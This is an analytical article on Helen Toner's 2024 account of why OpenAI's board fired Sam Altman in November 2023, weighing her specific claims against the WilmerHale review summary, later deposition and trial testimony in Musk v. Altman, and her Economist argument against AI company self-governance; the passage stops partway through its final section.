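# Helen Toner's 2024 account of what OpenAI's board was not told

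## The board, the firing and Toner's two public statements

Helen Toner is an Australian AI policy researcher who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2023. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nearly all of the staff demanded his return, the directors agreed to it within five days, and Toner left the board. In May 2024 she gave her first detailed public account of why they had fired him. She said Altman had for years kept information from the board and had sometimes lied to it. In the same week she and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired Altman, argued in The Economist that governments should stop relying on AI companies to govern themselves. OpenAI's new board rejected their version of events.

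How serious it is for a chief executive to be less than frank with his board depends partly on the board's job, and OpenAI's board had an unusual one.

### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab (Fortune, 2023). Its stated mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, benefits everyone. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the research would cost far more than they had, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company, and its duty was to the mission, not to investors.

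OpenAI published the main terms in 2019. Each investor negotiated a cap on returns in advance, and any returns above it went to the charity. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a legal commentary on the case, investors and employees signed an agreement stating that the charity's board would govern the company and that the company would serve the charity's purposes.

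Investors had no seat on the board either. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* pointed out that the directors could also decide whether and when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision had commercial consequences because Microsoft, the largest backer, had a licence only to technology that fell short of AGI.

The nonprofit board was very strong on paper, but it could use its powers only if it knew what was going on, and for that it relied heavily on the chief executive it was supposed to supervise. The outside directors had jobs elsewhere and saw what managers brought them. In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), an episode of The TED AI Show hosted by Bilawal Sidhu, Toner called the chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company". The company did sometimes keep directors well informed. In the Clearer Thinking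 podcast episode *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), she said it showed them a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, some nine months before the public saw the model.

Most boards rely to some extent on the chief executive for information, though a board that distrusts its chief executive can ask for documents, talk to other managers or hire its own advisers. OpenAI's board was more vulnerable than most because it had no investors on it with their own money at stake and their own reasons to ask difficult questions. The directors had full legal control of the company, but if Altman was not frank with them, they had little idea of when to use it.

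OpenAI announced a new structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a charity now named the OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's directors, but investors hold ordinary stock that gains value as the company does. Altman sits on the Foundation's board.

### The six directors

The board had six members in November 2023. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, Brockman (its president and the board's chairman) and Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora), McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Toner. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, noted that the board had lost three members earlier and seemed unable to replace them.

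The board had six seats, so the three independent directors needed a fourth vote, from one of Altman's co-founders, to remove him. Sutskever joined Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo in voting to fire Altman, and the four are often called the old board. In May 2026, jurors in Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, heard video testimony from Toner. Global News reported her saying that an approach from Sutskever was a starting point for the decision.

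McCauley had served the longest of the independent women on the board. She joined in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice's account of her deposition (2026), so she was a director of the charity before the for-profit company existed. She said she had been "cautiously optimistic" at the time, a phrase she and Toner had also used in The Economist in 2024.

Toner joined the board almost three years later. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September 2021, and Altman praised her "emphasis on safety, which is critical for our efforts and mission". She was then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research organisation that she had helped to found in 2019. CSET provides policymakers with analysis of what AI and other new technologies mean for national security. Toner had started working on the subject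 in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and had spent part of 2018 in China studying AI there. She had not built her career in Silicon Valley, and she later told Clearer Thinking that this left her freer to speak than others involved.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

The board announced the firing on a Friday. In OpenAI's (2023) statement that day, the directors said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was supposed to keep his post at the company. He quit the same afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported.

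Toner said on The TED AI Show that the four directors told almost nobody except their lawyers beforehand, because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop them if he suspected anything. The secrecy may well have allowed them to reach a vote, but it also meant that the staff and Microsoft, which had billions of dollars in the company, had no warning and no explanation except the phrase about candour.

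The board soon replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead AI work there. In a letter, OpenAI employees threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 threatened to quit, according to *He's Back* (Newman, 2023), and OpenAI has since said that over 95% of employees asked for his return. Sutskever, who had helped initiate the firing, changed his mind.

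Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*, summarised an interview Toner gave to The Wall Street Journal. Toner said that a lawyer for OpenAI warned her during those days that the firing might destroy the company, and that she would breach her legal duties as a director if she did not resign at once. She took this as intimidation. She thought that even the end of OpenAI might be compatible with its mission. This would be a bizarre view for a director of an ordinary company, but it was at least a defensible reading of this charity's paperwork, since her duty was to the mission and the company was a means to it.

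Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI said it had an agreement in principle for Altman to return (PBS, 2023). Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new initial board, with Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo as the other members. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. The details took another week to settle, and on 29 November Altman and Taylor wrote to the staff to confirm the new arrangement. Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for "investing a huge amount of effort" in reaching it.

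Altman had asked for a seat on the board, but the directors refused, according to Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming’*. One of the four directors who had fired him stayed on. The new board also promised an independent review of the events, and by 8 December it had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Toner has since stressed that this settlement was neither of the two outcomes employees had heard about during the crisis, which were Altman's immediate return with a board of his own choosing or the ruin of the company. Altman was back on the board by the following May.

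### Why Toner said little until 2024

In his introduction to the podcast, Sidhu says Toner kept quiet because the review was still going on and she had been advised to. That accounts for her silence over the winter. OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024, and when the podcast came out, Toner described it as her first long interview since the investigation closed.

It does not cover the five days in November, when an explanation would have helped the board most. Toner raised the point herself on Clearer Thinking in 2025. She said she understood why people were frustrated that the board had not shared more, but she described the reason only as "a long, complicated, and really not that interesting story". The reason presumably mattered to many of the employees who signed the letter. By her account, the public had settled within hours on a different story, in which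 frightened directors had tried to slow down progress, and the board published nothing that could change that view.

Toner had commented publicly on the firing before May 2024, and her remarks help in judging whether she made up her reasons afterwards. In the December 2023 interview that Robison summarised, she refused to give specifics but said that the firing was about trust and not about AI safety. After stepping down, she wrote on X that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Both remarks fit the statement of 17 November. The basic charge was therefore the same from the first day, and in 2024 she added examples.

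### Four statements in five days

The public exchange took place at the end of May 2024.

- On Sunday 26 May, Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, defended the firing and argued from their experience that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", so that governments must regulate.
- On Tuesday 28 May, The TED AI Show released the interview in which Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board".
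- At the end of that episode Sidhu read out a statement from Taylor, who said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and cited the WilmerHale review and the staff's support for Altman.
- On Thursday 30 May, Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that the review had not traced the firing to safety concerns and that they themselves had found Altman "highly forthcoming", as Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported.

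On the podcast, Toner accused Altman of three things that differ in seriousness: withholding information from the board, misleading it (leaving it with a false impression), and lying to it (telling it something he knew to be untrue). Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another, but press reports tended to conflate them.

The programme sent Altman a transcript and an invitation to respond a couple of hours before Sidhu recorded the ending, but Taylor replied instead. When Fox Business asked for comment, OpenAI pointed to the same statement, which *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* quotes in full.

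The podcast came out after the article but was not a follow-up to it. In a post on the day of its release, reproduced in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner wrote that she had recorded the episode a few weeks earlier. She also pointed out that most of it was about AI policy. The episode lasts forty minutes and spends about eight on OpenAI, roughly five of them on why the board fired Altman and the rest on why he came back.

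In the remaining half hour, she and Sidhu talked about facial recognition, scams that use cloned voices, the lack of a federal privacy law in the United States and how hard it is to regulate a technology when experts disagree about where it is heading. Toner came across as fairly moderate. She saw no need to regulate Spotify's playlists, thought existing agencies could handle many uses of AI with more staff and small changes to their powers, and was keenest on measures that would help governments learn what advanced systems can do. Sidhu admitted that he had expected her to want as many laws as possible.

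Hetzner and Fox Business both led with the eight minutes on OpenAI, in which Toner gave four examples of Altman's conduct towards the board. She said she could not share all the examples she knew of, and conceded that he had always had an innocent-sounding explanation for any single one.

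## Toner's claims and the evidence for each

Withholding, misleading and lying need different kinds of proof. A charge of withholding depends largely on what the board should have been told. Lying is the hardest to prove because it depends on what Altman knew when he spoke. Toner gave four examples. The one about ChatGPT involves withholding, the one about the OpenAI Startup Fund combines withholding with possible misleading, and the one about safety processes could be misleading or lying. She used the word "lying" only for the fourth, Altman's attempt to push her off the board.

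In 2024 outsiders could check very little of Toner's account. Hartree (2024), in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, went through the interview claim by claim and found no conclusive evidence against Altman. His opinion of Altman improved slightly, partly because he found an error Toner made about Altman's earlier career. He thought people should give almost no weight to general complaints that a chief executive is frightening or manipulative, because a journalist could find five employees to say so at nearly any large company. He wanted specific claims backed by evidence, or testimony from credible people willing to give their names.

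In Musk v. Altman, lawyers questioned the main figures under oath in 2025. In January 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of those depositions, which *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) excerpts. Jurors watched recordings of several of the depositions in May.

The case did not settle any of Toner's claims. On 18 May, an advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Even a ruling on the merits would have addressed whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust, not whether Altman lied to his directors.

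Altman's answer under oath was mostly general. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

### The ChatGPT launch

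Toner said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Altman has not disputed this. In a later interview, which Hartree quotes, he said that the company had thought of the launch as a low-key research release. He added that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months and that he had talked a lot with the board about a plan for releasing the company's models.

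There is good evidence that OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported that some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Much of the force of Toner's example comes from ChatGPT's later success, and it would be unfair to blame Altman for not telling the board about a success that nobody foresaw.

Apart from the number of users, a board might want to know about the launch because OpenAI was about to offer a chatbot to anyone, whereas people had until then mostly used GPT-3.5 through an interface for software developers. The Atlantic also reported that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened. This fits Altman's account of a minor release, but it also raises some doubt about how the company decided which releases were minor.

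Hartree's main objection was that Altman's silence would be clear misconduct only if he had broken a rule or expectation set by the board, and nobody had produced one. That still seems to be true, and Toner's testimony, if anything, suggests that there was none. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), The Verge's running report on the trial, she said that the news did not surprise her because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". That is a reasonable complaint about a chief executive, but if she was used to hearing little, she had presumably not secured a promise to be told more.

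Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board at the time, gave a stronger account. She testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being launched without any communication with them, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. She is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also called the launch "that whole massive thing", which sounds like a reaction after ChatGPT had taken off. If the directors complained only after the launch, Altman had fair warning of their concern before later releases but not before this one.

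McCauley agreed in her deposition that the board's not being told about ChatGPT was one of the incidents behind Altman's firing. As reported by The Mendocino Voice and by Lopatto and Field (2026) in another part of *All of the updates*, Altman's testimony covered the firing and the Startup Fund but not why he had told the directors nothing about ChatGPT. So Toner was right that the board was not told, and this counts as withholding if one thinks a mission-driven board should hear about any new public product, but it is weak evidence of deceit.

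### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Toner's second example was that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. The fund invests in other start-ups and carries OpenAI's name, so most people would assume OpenAI owned it.

In February 2024, OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the easiest way to start quickly, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It also said he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. According to Lopatto and Field, Altman said at the trial that he was the fund's general partner, the party that controls it, because he was the only executive without equity in OpenAI, and giving the role to anyone else would have had bad tax consequences. He said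 he never received any money from the fund.

OpenAI's claim that Altman owned the fund on paper without profiting from it is plausible. Hartree observed that OpenAI made its statement while the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company, when a false statement would have been risky. But Toner's complaint was that Altman had not told the board about the fund, and OpenAI's account explains only why he held it. If the tax arrangement had an innocent purpose, he could easily have disclosed it.

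In her deposition, Toner also described how the directors learned who owned the fund. At a dinner, founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board to ask, and the replies revealed that Altman was the owner. The directors first worried about fairness to OpenAI's investors, who might not benefit from the engineering help OpenAI was giving the fund's companies. They then worried about Altman's status as an independent director, because OpenAI's rules let only directors without a financial stake vote on certain conflicts between investors and the mission.

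In the deposition, Toner went further than she had on the podcast and said that Altman had "a financial stake in the fund". His sworn answer that he received no money does not quite contradict her, because a person can have a right to profits without ever receiving any. The fund's legal documents would presumably show whether he had such a right.

Hartree also looked for public statements by Altman that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. He found only narrower ones, such as Altman's remark to a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman has since confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. If he told the directors that he had no financial interest at all, he was wrong, whatever the truth about the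 fund. Toner may well be remembering private conversations, but no record of them is public. She has good evidence that Altman withheld his ownership of the fund, but her claim that he misled the board about his wider interests still rests mostly on her word.

### Safety processes

On the podcast, Toner said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that the directors therefore could not tell how well these were working. She gave no details, so Hartree thought the claim could be a big deal but had nothing to assess. Later evidence about three separate incidents has strengthened this claim more than her others.

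The first was in the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the three approvals was a factor in his firing. If their account is right, Altman gave the board false information about a safety process, as Toner had alleged, but the public evidence does not show whether he was dishonest or careless about the committee's decisions.

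In another incident, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint committee that was supposed to review the test. McCauley agreed that Altman's failure to tell the board about it was a further reason for firing him. This charge of withholding information is more serious than the one about ChatGPT because the test had bypassed the committee's review.

The incident that drew the most attention at the trial involved GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam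 Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker, and names Jason Kwon as the then head of the legal department.

Murati heard Altman's statement herself, so her testimony is much better evidence than an anonymous quotation. But he made the statement to an executive, not to the directors, so it is not an example of his giving the board inaccurate information. It does bear on whether he was honest about safety reviews, which the board had good reason to care about. McCauley's deposition shows how the directors learned of it. Asked whether Altman's misrepresentation about GPT-4 Turbo was among the reasons for the firing, she said yes, and that "we saw screenshots to that effect".

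It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo missed its review. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer asserted this while asking an expert on nonprofits to assume it was true. Sutskever, who had included the episode in his complaints to the board, said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the deployment safety board. If the review eventually happened, a false claim about legal advice would still be false, but the risk to the public would have been smaller.

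In the passage that Heath published, a lawyer described each incident and McCauley mostly answered "yes". Her answers are good evidence of what she thought the board had acted on, but they add little about what Altman said or knew.

### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper for policymakers that seemed critical of OpenAI and more favorable to Anthropic, a rival AI company. Altman objected to the paper while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner said on the podcast that the substance of the paper had nothing to do with the firing. She complained that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to try to get rid of her.

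Hartree compared three press accounts of this episode and found important differences. The New York Times reported that Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, which McCauley called "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal's sources said Altman had left one director with a misleading impression of another's view. The New Yorker's source said Altman had played directors off against each other "by lying about what other people thought". All the sources were anonymous, and Hartree noted that they could have been Toner and McCauley. Hartree judged the claim equivocal and leaned towards Altman.

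McCauley has now supported the claim by name and under oath, confirming that Altman was fired partly for falsely saying that she had said Toner should obviously leave the board. Toner testified that Altman had told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign, and that the director denied ever saying so. Field and Lopatto (2026), also in *All of the updates*, reported this.

This answers Hartree's doubt about anonymous sources. McCauley knows what she said about Toner, but she was not in the conversation between Altman and Sutskever, so she does not know first-hand how Altman put it. Sutskever does, but in his October 2025 deposition he recalled only that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman, not the specifics. He had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and he had at one point supported removing her.

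The charge is that Altman invented McCauley's support for removing Toner. A chief executive may properly argue that a director should leave, and Sutskever's answers also show that Altman was not alone in wanting Toner gone. Altman has said that he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection, and he might say that he read too much into a remark by McCauley. This is the best-supported allegation that he lied to a director, but it probably falls just short of proof because no document or first-hand witness has yet established what he said.

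Toner's deposition describes a similar, earlier episode. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down because Quora's product Poe used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that a conflict of interest disqualified a director only if that director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman offered a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was confusing staff. Altman promised to talk to D'Angelo about it. Toner later learned that he either had not done so or had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She thought that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active.

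She also described Altman delaying the addition of an AI safety expert to the board and proposing people with commercial backgrounds instead. On another occasion he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the politician Will Hurd's campaign, expecting Hurd to rejoin the board, but dropped the idea after three directors objected. Toner had said on the podcast that there were more examples she could not share, which Hartree had no way to assess. Some of these are now public, and they mostly concern resistance to oversight rather than lying. They come from Toner's side of the dispute.

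### The two executives

Toner's remaining claim was that in October 2023 two executives "suddenly started telling us about their own experiences with Sam". By her account, they said that they could not trust him and thought he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI, and they used the phrase "psychological abuse". She said they also sent the board screenshots of him lying and manipulating people, but had since tried to minimise what they had said.

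Press reports identified the two executives as Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever's lawyer had said that claims he had approached the board were "categorically false". Murati's lawyer had said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its actions. Murati had told staff that she gave directors feedback when they asked, and that Altman already knew all of it. Hartree called this claim "he said, she said" and suggested that Toner could settle it by releasing the screenshots.

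Sutskever's deposition has largely settled his half of the claim. He testified that he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo by disappearing email. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of turning them against each other. He thought the board should fire Altman, and had been considering this for at least a year, until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He said the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for the memo, while Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever reached out to her. The lawyer's denial might be true on a very narrow reading of "approached", but it gave the public a false picture. When he testified, Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers,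 so he had little reason to exaggerate his case against Altman.

Murati's position is more mixed. She testified that Altman was not always candid with her, undermined her as technology chief and set executives against one another. She said her concern was about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints Murati wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. In it she objected to constant changes of priority and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. This supports her statement that he already knew her views, at least about his management.

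Murati called her concerns "completely management related", which is hard to reconcile with her own testimony about the deployment safety board. But if she was the second executive, her testimony conflicts with Toner's claim that both executives thought Altman should not lead the company. Toner testified that Murati had been "totally uninterested" in telling her staff how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. Murati's name came first on the staff letter demanding Altman's return. She may have changed her mind when the company seemed about to collapse, or she may never have wanted what the directors thought she wanted. Toner's word is still the main evidence for the phrase "psychological abuse".

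The screenshots exist and the complaints were serious, but Murati and Sutskever were not really independent witnesses. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he agreed that he had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to several other people named in the memo who could have confirmed or denied what Murati told him. He had believed her and had not thought to check. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not withdraw the memo's conclusions. The directors did not ask Altman for his side before they fired him, so he had no chance to correct any mistakes in the memo.

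### Y Combinator and Loopt

Toner ended her account of the firing by saying that none of this was new. She said that Y Combinator, Altman's previous employer, had also fired him and that this "was hushed up at the time". She was relying on press reports from late 2023, including one in The Washington Post in which anonymous sources said that Y Combinator had asked him to leave.

Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, denied this. According to Graham, Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Graham's co-founder Jessica Livingston told Altman that he would have to choose between the two organisations. Altman agreed that Y Combinator should find someone else, and Graham said that they would have been just as happy for him to give up OpenAI instead.

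Hartree took Graham's word and marked the claim as false. He added that Toner could have found the problem with a simple search, because Graham had already told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word. Some commenters on Hartree's post disagreed, arguing that a man who must resign from one job because he will not leave another has in effect lost the first. They have a point about the word, but Toner cited the episode as evidence of a history of deception. Nothing in Graham's account suggests that Altman left because he had deceived anyone, so at best she overstated her case.

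Sutskever repeated the story in his memo, writing that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors" such as creating chaos and setting people against each other. His source was Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check the claim with Lightcap. The directors therefore had this third-hand claim before they voted.

Toner's other example was Loopt, a location-sharing start-up that Altman ran until its sale in 2012. She said that the management team had "apparently" asked the board twice to fire him for deceptive and chaotic behaviour. The Wall Street Journal had reported this in December 2023, citing people familiar with the matter and describing those who complained as a group of senior employees. Loopt's board kept him. Hartree gave the story little weight because the sources were anonymous and spoke more than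 ten years after the events, and because colleagues at failing start-ups often fall out.

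## OpenAI's rebuttal and the case against self-governance

Taylor and Summers relied mainly on the WilmerHale review rather than answering Toner point by point, so the strength of their rebuttal depends on what the lawyers found and whether those findings are relevant to her claims.

### The WilmerHale review

The old board had invited both men to join the new one, and they said their first step was to commission an outside review. They formed a committee of two, interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to Taylor's December 2023 update to his letter with Altman. The lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Toner and McCauley both contributed to the review.

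In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's conclusions:

- A breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing.
- The board's statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners.
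- The directors acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They did not foresee that the firing would destabilise the company.
- The board acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor added on a call with reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The written summary does not include the phrase "in good faith".

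None of this contradicts Toner's main charge. The directors' complaint was about what Altman told the board, while the third finding covers what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners. The second finding supports her a little. The November statement gave Altman's lack of candour as the reason for firing him, so WilmerHale accepted that this was the real reason.

The published summary of the findings does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman. It includes none of Toner's four examples, and Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Altman has since testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, but the summary is not enough to judge whether that is true.

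The finding about product safety is harder to reconcile with later evidence, because McCauley testified that Altman's misstatements about safety reviews were among the reasons for firing him. The finding and her testimony can both be true, since a director might object to hearing something false about a safety committee without thinking that GPT-4 itself was dangerous. But someone who read only the summary would have no reason to think safety reviews had come up.

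"Did not mandate removal" is a weaker statement than an acquittal, though it sounds like one. Hartree took "mandate" to mean "legally require", and could not tell whether even a proven lie to directors would meet that test. Boards normally have wide discretion over whether to keep a chief executive, and few kinds of misconduct would require them to remove one.

Hartree's better argument for Altman was that at least five of the new directors had presumably read the findings and still wanted him in charge, which would be surprising if WilmerHale had documented something egregious. This is evidence in Altman's favor, but the directors also had a practical reason to keep him, because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave when the previous board fired him. The new board strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Both changes would help with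 the sort of problem Toner described, but OpenAI did not link them to anything Altman had done.

### The unpublished report

OpenAI released only a summary of the report. In the Economist article, as quoted by Hartree, Toner and McCauley complained that the company had given few specifics and had not let employees, the press or the public see the report itself. Hartree had the impression that companies normally keep internal investigations private and that this summary was about as detailed as most. He also found the complaint somewhat ironic, since the old board had explained so little itself.

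This is a reasonable defence of an ordinary company's silence, but it works less well for directors who cite the investigation in a magazine to rebut a former colleague. If they want outsiders to give the investigation much weight, outsiders can fairly ask to see more of it.

The inquiry may not have produced a report that could be published. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker article, reported that it never produced a written one. OODA Loop had said the lawyers submitted a report in March 2024, while OpenAI mentioned only that WilmerHale had briefed the committee several times. If the findings were only given orally, Hartree's point about the five directors is somewhat weaker, because the three who joined that March may have relied on what Taylor and Summers told them.

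### "Highly forthcoming"

Reuters quoted Taylor and Summers as saying they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" over six months of "nearly daily contact with the company".

This testimony is very weak evidence about Altman's dealings with the previous board. He had just briefly lost his job over his candour with directors, and he knew the new ones were watching for the same problem. They had also endorsed him publicly, so they were partly defending their own judgement. Directors also have difficulty noticing what a chief executive leaves out. The old board learned who owned the Startup Fund only because of a conversation at a dinner, and until then its members might well have called Altman forthcoming too. The testimony would be stronger evidence against a charge that he lies constantly to everyone, because six months of close contact would probably have exposed that.

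The two men addressed only one of Toner's specific examples, the one about ChatGPT. They made much the same defence as Altman had, and did not claim that anyone had told the board.

In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, accused Taylor and Summers of attacking a straw man. He noted that they rejected a safety motive the old board had never claimed, and that their article never used the word "candor". He is right about the mismatch. But many people did believe that a safety scare lay behind the firing, and Reuters described the former directors as alleging this, so the correction was worth making even though it did not answer Toner.

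Both Marcus and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supports. Marcus thought it safe to conclude from the summary that Altman's actions had played some part in the breakdown of trust, although WilmerHale did not apportion blame in its published findings. Mowshowitz thought Taylor had nearly corroborated Toner's particular claims by disputing none of them. But a company chairman has many reasons not to argue over details in public, including legal advice, so his silence is weak evidence either way.

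### The argument in The Economist

Toner's dispute with Altman is about one man's honesty. The article she wrote with McCauley makes a more general argument, which could be right even if she is wrong about some of the incidents. It goes roughly like this:

1. The pursuit of profit puts pressure on AI companies, and what is profitable will not always be good for the public.
2. OpenAI's structure was a serious attempt to resist that pressure. "If any company could have successfully governed itself", Toner and McCauley wrote, it would have been OpenAI.
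3. The attempt failed.
4. So governments must start building effective rules now.

The article argues that self-governance cannot "reliably" withstand profit incentives, which allows that it might sometimes work. This is more careful than the headline, which says AI firms "mustn't govern themselves".

According to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, which summarises the rest of the article, they also warned against rules that stifle innovation and burden small companies disproportionately. They wanted policymakers to act independently of the leading AI companies, which might otherwise shape the rules to suit themselves. They made two modest, concrete suggestions, transparency requirements and a system for tracking incidents.

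The first premise is the easiest to defend. Toner told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that AI companies need billions of dollars for chips and data centres, and that they compete for researchers who want to work wherever the most advanced work is happening. As a result, she said, the launch date in some companies determines how much safety work gets done, when it should be the other way round (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI's safety research staff that February, told the same hearing that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor" and that the whole industry had the same incentives (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Both witnesses had left on bad terms or with serious doubts, but few people dispute the incentives they described.

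The second premise is only half right. The directors had unusually strong legal powers, but they depended on Altman for most of their information. A company that was serious about governing itself could have given its directors their own staff and a routine right to see documents. Lawfare, the legal affairs site, has argued that independent safety functions do not work if they exist only at board level, and that a company also needs them inside its teams. The failure of self-governance at OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence about a system that gives directors both strong formal powers and good information.

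### Did profit cause the failure?

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. In one sense the structure plainly failed, since the directors used their most important power and had to reverse themselves within five days. But factors other than profit could explain that reversal.

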